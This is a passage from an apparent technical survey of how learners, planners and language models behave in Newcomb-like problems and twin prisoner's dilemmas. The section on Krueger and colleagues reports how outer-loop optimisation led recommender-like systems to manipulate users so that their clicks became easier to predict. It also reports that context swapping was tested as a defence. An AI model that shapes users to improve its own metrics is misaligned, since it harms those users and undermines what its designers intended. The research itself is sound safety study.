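REINFORCE moves towards two-boxing because it credits each reward to the action just before it. A cruder learner can avoid this mistake by ignoring individual actions. It follows one policy for a while, adds up the rewards, tries a slightly different policy and keeps whichever earned more. In the numerical Newcomb problem, a policy that one-boxes with probability p earns 5 + 5p per round. The policy with the higher p therefore earns more in any comparison that lasts long enough, and the learner's p rises to 1.

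A learner that scores whole policies learns slowly because rewards vary widely from round to round, while policies with p = 0.5 and p = 0.6 differ by only 0.5 in average reward. It needs about 1,000 rounds with each policy before this difference is twice its standard error, the typical size of the sampling noise. If it kept p at 0.5 and compared actions instead, it would need only about 16 rounds to establish, to the same standard, that two-boxing earns 5 more. In this problem, however, acting on that comparison would lead it to the worse policy.

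Bell and colleagues note that in most earlier work on learning in Newcomblike problems, the learner assigns values to whatever it chooses, usually a policy. Such a learner ends up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility among those it considered. In Death in Damascus, a learner that considered only always staying and always fleeing would therefore never find the policy of tossing a coin.

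### Repeating what has worked well

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considers a learner that faces a series of similar Newcomb-like problems and makes whichever choice has been followed by high rewards in the past, a rule often called the law of effect. Oesterheld shows that this rule leads to evidential decision theory, and describes the result as trivial to prove. The average past reward after a choice estimates that choice's evidential value. The learner never needs to work out what would have happened if it had chosen differently, which no observation could confirm.

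Whether this proves that reward-driven learners one-box depends on what counts as a choice. If the learner scores actions, and all its data come from one randomising policy that the predictor reads, the evidential values equal the causal ones, so the learner takes both boxes even though it is an evidential decision theorist. If it scores policies instead, the same evidential rule leads it to one-box.

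Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, remarks that reinforcement learning algorithms usually choose policies rather than single actions, since the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. But an algorithm can choose a policy without scoring whole policies. Q-learning and REINFORCE, for example, build a policy from rewards credited to actions. Oesterheld left the question of which decision theory, if any, describes current algorithms to future research.

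### Evolution among types of reasoner

Natural selection also scores a whole decision rule rather than a single action. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, study a population of people and a population of predictors. Each person is paired at random with a predictor, who predicts their choice. Some people, called "backtrackers", take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utility, so they one-box. The others ignore it and two-box. The predictors can observe a person's type, and Albert and Heiner find that evolution favours the backtrackers.

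This could happen quickly. In the numerical Newcomb problem, backtrackers earn 10 and the others earn 5. If each type reproduces in proportion to its payoff, the ratio of backtrackers to others doubles every generation, so backtrackers that start as 1% of the population become a majority after seven generations.

Selection here scores a way of reasoning, which exists before the prediction and influences both the prediction and the choice, so no cause has to run backwards in time. Albert and Heiner include a causal analysis to show that their result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. The result does require predictors to be able to tell the types apart. If they couldn't, both types would find the opaque box full equally often, two-boxers would earn 5 more, and evolution would favour them. A mutant that looked like a backtracker but took both boxes would earn even more, 15, until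 predictors stopped relying on appearances. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, later programmed an evolutionary contest that included functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that a predictor may also be running.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are optimisation methods that apply a similar kind of selection to a policy's parameters. The program makes many slightly altered copies of the current policy, runs each one, and moves the current policy towards the copies that received more reward. It uses only the total reward from each run, so it doesn't have to work out how much each action contributed.

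Whether this leads to one-boxing depends on which policy the predictor reads. Suppose the current policy has p = 0.5 and the program tries copies with p = 0.6 and p = 0.4. It estimates the slope by dividing the difference between their average rewards by 0.2.

| What the predictor reads | Copy with p = 0.6 earns | Copy with p = 0.4 earns | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy | 8 | 7 | +5 |
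| Only the unaltered policy, p = 0.5 | 7 | 8 | −5 |

In the bottom row, both copies benefit equally from the forecast, so the comparison shows only how often each also took the transparent box. The slope is the same as for REINFORCE. The hypothetical trial of the autonomous car had the same flaw, because other drivers couldn't tell which style the car was using.

A slow predictor causes a milder version of the problem. If a trial lasts T rounds and the predictor keeps expecting the unaltered policy for the first k rounds, the slope is −5 during those rounds and +5 afterwards. The estimate has the right sign only if T is more than twice k. If other drivers need six months to get used to a new driving style, each trial would have to last more than a year.

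### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested what happens when a second optimiser scores whole learners that are themselves short-sighted. They were worried about systems such as news recommenders, which can become more accurate either by learning to predict users' clicks better or by changing users until their clicks are easier to predict. Designers presumably want only the first. One precaution is to train the recommender on immediate results alone, so that it has no reason to influence its future users. The paper describes the incentive to change users as still present, because doing so would improve performance, but hidden from the learner.

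To check whether such incentives stay hidden, Krueger and colleagues built a very small environment, a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action. It receives these rewards:

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Agent defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Agent cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

If we multiply these rewards by 10 and add 10, they become 5, 0, 15 and 10. This is the numerical Newcomb problem with cooperation as one-boxing and the agent's last action as the prediction.

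Defecting raises the current reward by ½, whatever the agent did before, but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −½. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so only the current reward counts, and defecting is optimal for the agent's objective. The agent can't observe its previous action, and its starting state is random.

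The test measures whether a learner that its designers meant to be short-sighted really is. An agent therefore passes if it defects, even though cooperation earns more in the long run.

Plain REINFORCE passed the test by almost always learning to defect. Its policy had a single parameter, which set the probability of defecting. Without credit for later rewards, the slope for cooperating is −½, which corresponds to the slope of −5 in Newcomb's problem.

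### Adding population-based training

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues published in 2017. It trains many learners at once, each in its own copy of the environment. After each interval of a set number of steps, it ranks the learners and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also makes small random changes to each learner's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. Engineers normally use it to find good settings during training. In this experiment, the ranking used only the reward on the last step of the interval.

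The individual learners still used REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, and the rewards hadn't changed, but the populations now often learned to cooperate. Cooperation was more common with larger populations (the experiments used 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and with shorter intervals. Small populations and long intervals mostly produced defection.

Krueger and colleagues had expected both patterns. Short intervals give the outer loop more chances to act before the learners drift into defection, and a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for it to copy. They drew each learner's initial parameter from a standard normal distribution, so the most cooperative of 10 learners would typically start by cooperating about 82% of the time, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96%. REINFORCE also changes a nearly deterministic policy very slowly, which gives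 the outer loop time to copy it to other learners.

The learning rate may also matter. The experimenters drew initial learning rates between 0.01 and 1, and a learner with the lowest rate takes about 100 times as many updates to drift into defection as one with the highest. An outer loop that favours cooperative learners will therefore tend to favour slow ones. But population-based training also copies the policy parameters many times in each training run. As the paper points out, this gives it more control than methods that only choose hyperparameters, so an ordinary search over learning rates would probably have a weaker effect.

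A second test showed the same pattern in supervised learning, where a program learns to predict given targets. The program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying on the next step and became easy to predict. This trick added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step but removed all of the other number's variance from the next step's error. Programs trained in the ordinary way didn't use the trick, while population-based training with many learners often produced programs that did.

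### A longer horizon or a correlation

Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations for the cooperation. The first is that the outer loop optimises over a longer time than the learners do. An interval of several steps includes rewards from earlier cooperation, so a learner that cooperates early scores better by the end of it.

This can't fully explain the cooperation, because cooperation also appeared with an interval of one step, where the reward for cooperating arrives only after the ranking. The other explanation is that a learner's current policy is correlated with its previous action. A learner that tends to cooperate now probably also cooperated on the last step, and therefore receives a higher reward.

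A longer horizon makes the system more patient but not evidential, because cooperating now causes a better reward on the next step. The correlation between the current and previous actions gives an evidential reason to cooperate, because the current action can't change the previous one and is only a sign of it.

If a policy cooperates with probability p and was already in place on the previous step, its expected reward is (p − 1)/2, which rises with p even though the score covers a single step. Only the fifth of the population that the outer loop has just overwritten gets a reward that depends on a different policy's last action.

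The paper illustrates this with five learners that cooperate until one suddenly starts to defect. It works through the first two steps and says that the cycle repeats. But if we keep applying its rules, with no learning inside the interval and no further random changes, the defection dies out. Learners 3 to 5 cooperate and earn 0 throughout.

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Replacement after the step |
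|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, earns ½ | Cooperates, earns 0 | Learner 2 becomes a copy of learner 1 |
| 2 | Defects, earns −½ | Defects, earns ½ | Learner 1 becomes a copy of learner 2 (no change) |
| 3 | Defects, earns −½ | Defects, earns −½ | Learner 1 becomes a copy of a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, earns −1 | Defects, earns −½ | Learner 1 becomes a copy of a cooperator (no change) |
| 5 | Cooperates, earns 0 | Defects, earns −½ | Learner 2 becomes a copy of a cooperator |
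| 6 | Cooperates, earns 0 | Cooperates, earns −1 | Learner 2 becomes a copy of a cooperator (no change) |
| 7 | Cooperates, earns 0 | Cooperates, earns 0 | None needed |

A new defector does well for one step, while its environment still reflects earlier cooperation, and then falls behind. That step is enough for defection to spread to a second learner, but not to take over.

### The control experiments

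To separate the explanations, Krueger and colleagues tested two other algorithms, each with only one of the proposed causes. The first replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner as the outer loop, which adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over the last T steps. It produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1, as expected if it worked by lengthening the horizon. The result also shows that the effect can occur without copying the best learners.

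The second control was an ε-greedy Q-learner with no outer loop, 10% exploration, and a discount factor of zero. It averaged all the rewards it had received for each action. If its previous action were equally likely to be defection or cooperation, it would estimate 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating. But an ε-greedy learner usually repeats its last action, so defection mostly follows defection, and likewise for cooperation. This lowers the estimate for defecting and raises the one for cooperating, so the two can end up close together.

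The learner cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of the five runs shown in the main text, but only ten of the 30 runs in the appendix, which include those five, led mostly to cooperation. The experimenters also had to choose the starting point by hand, setting the first state to "cooperated last time" and giving the learner one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −½. Without an initial push of this kind, the learner always ended up defecting.

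The numbers fit the earlier variance formula for data from several policies well. With 10% exploration split evenly between two actions, the learner takes its less-favoured action 5% of the time. According to the formula, the estimated values of cooperating and defecting should then both be about −0.05 when the learner cooperates in about 89% of rounds. In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed around −0.07. In the other runs, they settled at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, so exploration kept confirming that defecting was better, as in the two-boxing regime of an ε-greedy learner in Newcomb's problem.

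Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, and the cooperation persisted, though they don't claim to have proved that it lasts forever. These runs are good evidence that a correlation alone can sustain cooperation in a learner that gives no weight to the future. They are weaker evidence that this happens often, because the results depended heavily on the starting point.

### Context swapping

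To keep a short-sighted learner short-sighted, designers need to break the link between what it does and what it later receives. Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates the learners through the copies of the environment in a fixed order. With 100 learners and 100 copies, a learner takes one step in the first copy, the next step in the second, and so on. If there are more learners than steps between rankings, no learner returns to a copy before the next ranking.

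A learner that cooperates now improves the next reward of whichever learner takes over its copy. Since the outer loop compares learners with each other, cooperating puts a learner at a disadvantage by helping a competitor. Swapping also breaks the correlation, because the last action in a learner's current copy was another learner's. In Newcomb's problem, this means each learner faces a forecast of another learner, so the slope returns to −5.

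Context swapping brought both tests close to the results without an outer loop, and no Q-learning run with it led mostly to cooperation. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The paper doesn't explain this, but learners in a small population may often take over from copies of themselves, which would restore some of the correlation. This would be a general weakness of the method, since swapping with a copy that follows the same policy leaves the forecast as accurate as before.

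### News recommendation

The last experiment used a simplified news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrived, a small neural network tried to predict which article the user would click, and its prediction determined the top article. Users became more interested in the type of article they saw at the top. The more a type of user already liked the top article, the more often users of that type returned.

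The network learned only to predict the current click, so it had no direct incentive to change its users. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 networks trained separately with 20 trained under population-based training, which ranked them by accuracy every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Population-based training made the networks accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further and the mix of users shift more quickly. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left.

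Faster learning alone could have caused some of this, so comparing networks at equal accuracy is more informative. Networks under the outer loop had changed their users more than separately trained networks with the same accuracy when that accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues think that only fairly strong predictors can take advantage of the incentive. But the comparison doesn't fully separate cause and effect, because accurate prediction is also easier for a service that has lost most of its user types.

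In the news service, context swapping mainly made it harder for the separately trained networks to learn, and it didn't noticeably reduce the changes in users under population-based training. The copies of the news service diverge as each gains and loses different users, so the right prediction in one copy may be wrong in another. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the copies differ only in the last action, and defecting is the better short-sighted choice in every copy. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for the news service and included the test for completeness.

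They also built the feedback from recommendations to users into the simulation, so the experiment tests whether an outer loop amplifies an existing effect, not how strongly real readers respond. The pattern held for other rates of change as long as the mix of users started out nearly even and changed faster than their interests did. The network had a single hidden layer of 100 units, and the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a commercial recommender. A company could create an outer loop without population-based training by testing several versions of its recommender on separate groups of users for a few months and keeping the version with the most accurate predictions.

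## Agents that plan with a model of themselves

The learners discussed so far estimate values from past rewards. A planning agent instead uses a model, a set of beliefs about what follows from what, to compute the expected reward of its options before it acts. Its designer has to specify which probabilities enter that computation, so a planner's decision theory is a design choice. The choice matters in Newcomb's problem if the model covers the agent itself, because the agent's action can then be evidence about the prediction.

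### Three ways to value a plan

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends the two theories to agents that act several times. In its model, a hidden state s influences both what the agent does and what it observes. In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box. The agent also assigns a probability to each of its possible future actions. These probabilities must all be above zero, because the agent cannot condition on an action that has zero probability.

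Let h be everything that has happened so far, a the next action, e the next observation and π the agent's plan for the rest of its life. To value a plan, the agent takes each possible e, adds its reward to the value of continuing from there, and weights the sum by the probability of e. The three versions differ only in that probability:

- Action-evidential value uses P(e | h, a), so the next action counts as evidence about s.
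- Policy-evidential value uses P(e | h, π), so the whole plan counts as evidence, including what the agent would do in situations that may never arise.
- Causal value uses P(e | h, do(a)), where do(a) means that an outside intervention sets the action. The agent's belief about s then depends only on h.

The causal version is the same whether the agent intervenes on its action or its policy. Intervening on an action cuts the link from the hidden state s to that action, so the action carries no information about s. Interventions on later actions carry none either, and they come too late to affect the next observation. P(e | h, do(π)) is therefore the same as P(e | h, do(a)). Past actions are still evidence for a causal planner, because they are part of h.

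The two evidential forms can disagree with each other, and an evidential planner can also disagree with a causal one. Suppose half of a population has a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Having the parasite costs 10 and petting a kitten earns 1. Infected people pet a kitten 80% of the time and healthy people 20%. An evidential planner treats petting as evidence of infection, so it values petting at −7 and not petting at −2, and doesn't pet. A causal planner values petting at −4 and not petting at −5, because petting doesn't cause infection, so it pets.

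Everitt and colleagues then add a doctor who cures the parasite for a fee of 4, and make the kitten less likely to appear if the agent is infected. The action-evidential planner values staying at home at about −4.3, so it goes to the doctor. The policy-evidential planner already treats its policy of not petting a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it values staying at home at about −3.5 and doesn't go.

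However, the −3.5 depends on the odd assumption that an agent that has already fallen ill still takes a second action, which has no effect and matches the plan only half the time. This makes illness look less likely under the plan. If that idle action always matched the plan, staying at home would be worth about −5.1 and both planners would see the doctor. The intuition behind the example works if the agent conditions on its disposition not to pet kittens, which gives −2, but the formal definition conditions on the actions that actually occur.

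### Paying for a contract

In Newcomb with Precommitment, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that costs it $2,000 if it later takes both boxes. If it signs, the predictor expects it to take only the opaque box and fills that box. Without a contract, the predictor errs 1% of the time, and the agent initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. Both forms of evidential decision theory give the same values here.

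| Policy | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, then one-box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, then two-box | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, then one-box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, then two-box | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The evidential planner refuses the contract because it expects to one-box anyway. It would pay at most $10,000, as insurance against a mistaken prediction. The causal planner signs and then one-boxes. Going by the table, it would pay up to $499,000, but the contract is worth more than that because the $501,000 it expects without the contract is based on a 50% chance of a full box. If it recognised that the predictor would identify it as a two-boxer, it would expect only $11,000 without the contract and would pay up to $989,000.

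Signing causes the prediction, so this is ordinary causal reasoning. An observer who saw only the final choice might still think the agent was an evidential decision theorist.

### Looking into the box

In Newcomb with Looking, the agent may look into the opaque box before it chooses. The predictor is equally accurate whether or not the agent looks.

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
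|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The causal planner takes both boxes and is indifferent to looking inside first. The evidential planners refuse to look, although looking is free, because they predict that they would then take both boxes. Once an agent has seen the contents, its action is no longer evidence about them, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. The action-evidential planner would pay up to $489,000 to avoid seeing the contents.

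Looking and then one-boxing has a policy-evidential value of $990,000, as high as any in the table. The policy-evidential planner can't adopt this policy, though, because Everitt and colleagues require a plan to be time-consistent, meaning that the agent would still want to carry it out at every later step. If the agent had to look, all three planners would therefore take both boxes and earn about $11,000 on average, while an agent that had committed to one-boxing would earn about $990,000.

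The same conflict arises in the numerical Newcomb problem if the agent can see into the opaque box and one-boxes with probability p whatever it sees. The evidential value of two-boxing is 5 higher than that of one-boxing whether the agent sees a full or an empty box, but always one-boxing still has the highest policy value.

### Which one-boxers are evidential

A learner that compares whole policies by their average reward would keep one-boxing even with the box open, as long as the predictor responds to its policy. An evidential decision theorist would not. The two also differ in the parasite example, but here the learner agrees with the causal planner. It would pet kittens, because a policy of petting them doesn't change how many people are infected and so earns 1 more than a policy of not petting.

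| Choice that maximises | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with the box open | Kitten and parasite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential value of the action | One-box | Two-box | Don't pet |
| Causal value of the action | Two-box | Two-box | Pet |
| Policy value | One-box | One-box | Pet |

One-boxing in the standard Newcomb problem is therefore weak evidence that a learner follows evidential decision theory. Most of the one-boxing learners discussed so far would be better described as maximising policy value, or as stuck with estimates from a mixture of policies.

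A causal planner can also one-box without a contract if its designer leaves the hidden state out of the model. Suppose the designer specifies only that one-boxing is followed by $1,000,000 in 99% of cases and attributes the other 1% to chance. With no hidden state to hold fixed, intervening on the action gives the same probabilities as conditioning on it. Everitt and colleagues show that any model can be rewritten this way without affecting either evidential planner, though the causal planner's behaviour may change. They consider it an open question which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

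They judge a decision theory by how much utility an agent gets by following it. Causal planning does badly by that standard in the Newcomb problems, and evidential planning does badly in the parasite problems, so they accept neither.

### Scoring policies by their worst case

Aryal and colleagues built a planner that assigns values to whole policies. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020. A Bayesian agent gives each possible world a probability and averages over the worlds. An infra-Bayesian agent can also keep a set of possible worlds without assigning probabilities to them. It then values each policy by its lowest expected reward in any world in the set, and picks the policy with the highest value.

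In one of the paper's tests, one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Either probability may change at every step, for unknown reasons. No matter how well the first machine has been paying, the infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second, which guarantees at least 0.4 on average.

This caution can greatly reduce the agent's reward. In another test, the better of two machines sometimes carried a hidden trap with a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds had traps, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss relative to the best policy was 9.6, against 610 for a greedy Bayesian agent whose prior wrongly put traps in only 1% of worlds. When only 1% of worlds had traps and the Bayesian agent's prior was correct, the infra-Bayesian agent lost 39.6 and the Bayesian agent lost 0.4.

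In the Newcomb test, the opaque box could hold 10 and the transparent box held 1, with predictor accuracies from 0.5 to 1. At each step, the agent computed the value of every policy on a grid of one-boxing probabilities, chose the best one and drew an action from it. The program then passed both the policy and the action to the environment. In averages over 1,000 episodes, the agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.55, the optimal threshold. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing earns 9 on average and always two-boxing earns 2.

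The agent's choices here result almost entirely from the model it was given. That model contains the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the forecast depends on the policy, and Aryal and colleagues say that "there is nothing to be learned". Because there is only one possible world, the worst case is also the average case, and any planner that maximised policy value on the same grid would have made the same choices. The result is therefore no evidence that an infra-Bayesian agent could discover such a predictor for itself.

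The worst-case rule would make a difference if the agent didn't know the predictor's accuracy. Suppose it knows only that the accuracy is between 0.5 and 1 in the numerical Newcomb problem. A policy that one-boxes with probability p earns an average of 10 − 5p at an accuracy of 0.5 and 5 + 5p at an accuracy of 1. The smaller of these is largest at p = 0.5, so the infra-Bayesian agent would toss a fair coin and average 7.5 whatever the accuracy. A Bayesian agent that considered all accuracies in the range equally likely would expect 7.5 from every policy, so it would have no preference among them.

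Infra-Bayesianism may also help in Newcomb with Looking. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps a record of the value its policy would have earned in them. This should let the agent stick to its original plan, which the evidential planners can't do. The tests cover only problems with a single state, so they don't show whether this works when the agent can look into the box.

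### Agents that learn to predict themselves

An agent without a ready-made model has to learn how its own behaviour relates to the rest of the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study Bayesian agents that do this. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that specifies both the agent's policy and its environment. The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its observations, and plans by action-evidential value. Meulemans and colleagues chose this rule partly because it allows new forms of cooperation, and partly because current sequence-prediction models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

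Such an agent may cooperate with a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, depending on its prior, the beliefs it starts with. If the prior treats its policy and its environment as independent, the agent learns nothing about the other player from its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that it then behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, so it defects in a single-round game. Predicting its own actions is therefore not enough to make an agent cooperate. An earlier design, Self-AIXI, also predicts its own actions, but it keeps those beliefs separate from its beliefs about the environment.

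In the paper's main example, two identical agents play the game repeatedly and care only about the current round, so neither has a reason to reward or punish the other. Each agent initially assigns some probability w to the other player being an exact copy of itself. It assigns the remaining probability to the other player's policy being drawn independently from the same set of deterministic policies.

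In the numerical Newcomb problem, mutual cooperation earns each player 10 and mutual defection earns each player 5. If the other player is a copy, cooperating therefore earns the agent 5 more than defecting. If it isn't, cooperating earns 5 less than defecting, whatever the other player does. The agent therefore cooperates once it is more than 50% confident that it faces a copy.

Even mutual defection raises this confidence. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the prior would defect in every round so far. The record of mutual defection then has probability m if the players are copies, because they share one policy, and m² if they are independent. The odds in favour of a copy are therefore w to (1 − w)m. At w = 0.2, the agents defect until m falls below 0.25 and cooperate in every round after that. If the prior assigns a probability of 0.25 or more to policies that defect forever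 against a defector, m never falls below 0.25 and the agents never cooperate.

Random exploration would probably destroy this cooperation. Deterministic copies with the same history always act alike, so one exploratory move that the other player didn't match would rule out the copy hypothesis, and both agents would defect from then on. If the prior included randomising copies, a mismatch wouldn't rule out the hypothesis. But randomising copies share a policy and draw their actions separately, so an agent's own action would be weaker evidence of what the other player is doing.

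The cooperating agents also never test the belief that keeps them cooperating. As the probability they assign to defecting approaches zero, they need some other way to predict what would happen if they defected. Meulemans and colleagues take the limit of beliefs in which the agent defects more and more rarely, but its copy defects whenever it does. Without that assumption, an agent that knew its own policy would get no new evidence from its action, as the tickle defence describes.

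An ordinary Bayesian agent can reach the same outcome if one of its hypotheses is that the environment copies its action. With the same prior weight on this hypothesis, it cooperates under essentially the same condition. It falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate, while the self-predicting agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that the other player will cooperate. This resembles Kosoy's earlier remark that a repeated one-boxer would come to believe that taking one box makes the money appear. An observer can't tell from behaviour alone which of the two beliefs an agent holds.

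Meulemans and colleagues argue that a high prior probability of facing a copy is reasonable, because a world with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a prior that favours simple worlds always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. But this information may be too weak to pass the 50% threshold, so the proof is not a general argument for cooperation. When agents are also uncertain about their rewards, then for any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make each policy look optimal and that experience never contradicts. For example, an agent may never try cooperating because it believes cooperation would be catastrophic.

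### Learning value as a function of the policy

Another approach, which Bell and colleagues mentioned as a possible remedy for value-based learning, is to learn the value of policies directly. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020) had already tried this in ordinary Markov decision processes. The paper points out that a conventional value function is trained on data from many past policies, without information about which policy produced which data. The same omission lets a replay buffer mix up the predictor's responses to different policies.

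A policy evaluation network is a neural network that takes a policy as input and predicts its total reward. To train one, experimenters ran many policies and recorded each one's total reward. They then adjusted a new policy step by step to raise its predicted reward, without collecting more data. Because a policy may be a large neural network, they summarised it by its responses to a small set of artificial test states, which they also optimised during training. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) develops this method further.

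In a problem with two states, Harb and colleagues sampled 40 random policies and used some of them to train the network. The directions of improvement it learned were close to the exact ones, with a few differences near the edges of the policy space.

In the numerical Newcomb problem, such a network would take p as input and learn to predict 5 + 5p. Following the slope of +5 would lead to one-boxing if the predictor had responded separately to each policy used in training. The best policy is at the edge of the range, p = 1, but small errors in the network's prediction there would matter little as long as the slope stayed positive.

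This method could also help in the version where REINFORCE got stuck, in which the predictor fills a visible box only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. A policy evaluation network could use "the box is full" as a test state, record what each policy would do there, and learn that policies more likely to one-box in that state earn more.

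## Language models trained against copies or by a judge

Language models learn from text that includes arguments for both causal and evidential decision theory, so a model can discuss Newcomb's problem before anyone trains it on such problems. Its later training usually includes reinforcement learning with a policy-gradient method. The policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible answers to a prompt, an action is one complete answer, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers can compare the trained model's choices with its statements about decision theory, which they can't do with a Q-learner.

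When copies of a model earn rewards that depend on one another's answers, the environment responds to the model's policy, because every copy follows that policy. If a judge, either a person or another model, scores an answer by what it suggests about the outcome, the reward depends on the judge's own decision theory.

### Grading answers against their own group

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports a first experiment with copies. The experimenters trained Kimi K2.6, a large language model from Moonshot AI, on one-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself, then asked it about decision theory.

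Each prompt told Kimi that another instance with the same weights was reading the same prompt. Each instance earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 and the other earns 2. Multiplying these payoffs by 5 and adding 5 gives 10, 5, 0 and 15, so this is the numerical Newcomb problem with a copy in place of the predictor.

The experimenters wrote 32 prompts. Some are stories, such as one about two fishing captains who each decide whether to limit their catch. Others are bare formatting tasks. In one, Kimi writes a haiku, and the payoff depends only on whether each copy's haiku mentions a river. No prompt contains words like "prisoner", "defect" or "Newcomb", but Kimi reliably recognised the game. In half the prompts, a lone defector gains 10 instead of 2.

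At each training step, Kimi wrote a group of 16 answers to each prompt. An answer's grade was the average payoff it would have earned against each of the other 15. Training reinforced the answer by the difference between its grade and the group's average grade, a method known as group-relative policy optimisation.

Suppose a share c of a large group cooperates. With the standard payoffs, the grades are:

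cooperating answer: c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1

defecting answer: c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c

The group average is c(2c − 1) + (1 − c)2c = c. Relative to that average, a cooperating answer scores c − 1 and a defecting answer scores c. Whenever the group contains both kinds of answer, the first score is negative and the second is positive, so the update makes defection more likely. Since the average payoff equals c, it falls as training proceeds. As with REINFORCE, the update omits the response term, and subtracting the group average does not restore it.

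In a group of 16, the pressure to defect is slightly stronger because an answer doesn't play against itself. A cooperating answer therefore plays against one fewer cooperator than a defecting answer does, which widens the gap between their grades from 1 to 17/15.

The 16 prompts with the larger temptation behave differently. A defecting answer there earns 10c, and the group average is 9c − 8c².

| Share cooperating | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Average | Defector's grade, temptation of 10 | Average, temptation of 10 |
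|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 9 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.82 |

In these prompts, cooperating 56% of the time earns about 2.5, while always cooperating earns 1. If Kimi starts out cooperating more than 56% of the time, training first raises its average payoff and then lowers it to 0. Training also pushes harder towards defection here than in the standard prompts. When 90% of answers cooperate, the gap between the two grades is 8.2, compared with 1 in the standard prompts.

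They also weaken the link between defecting and causal decision theory. An evidential reasoner cooperates with a copy only if its own choice is strong enough evidence about the copy's, which depends on how unsure it is of its own policy. The experimenters derive that, for it to cooperate in the standard prompts, uncertainty about the policy must account for more than half of the variance in the action. The same threshold applies to a learner with data from several policies. A reasoner that considers every probability of cooperating equally likely defects, because its uncertainty about the policy accounts for only one third of the variance. When the temptation is 10 and the average probability of cooperating is 50%, the threshold rises to five sixths. An evidential reasoner could sensibly defect in half of the prompts on which Kimi learned to defect.

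### What changed in Kimi K2.6

Training took 70 steps, or about 36,000 answers, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The experimenters chose prompts on which Kimi's initial rate of cooperation varied, and stopped when training had converged.

The three published answers respond to a prompt about two market vendors who either hold their price or slash it. At step 1, Kimi's reasoning started with slashing as the dominant choice, switched several times, and ended with holding the price, on the grounds that an identical copy would "output exactly what I output". The conclusion was the same at step 35. At step 70, Kimi chose to slash. Its reasoning still included the premise that the copy would reason identically, but the conclusion drawn from it was now that both would slash.

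The early answers overstate how closely the copies match. Kimi samples its answers at random, so two copies with the same weights and prompt can disagree. If all 16 answers in a group make the same choice, they all receive the average grade and training has nothing to reinforce. Therefore, only groups in which copies had disagreed changed Kimi's choices.

After training, Kimi favoured causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. The experimenters asked the open question "What do you think is the correct decision theory?" and collected 1,000 samples. Kimi's other answers mostly favoured functional decision theory or its close relatives rather than evidential decision theory.

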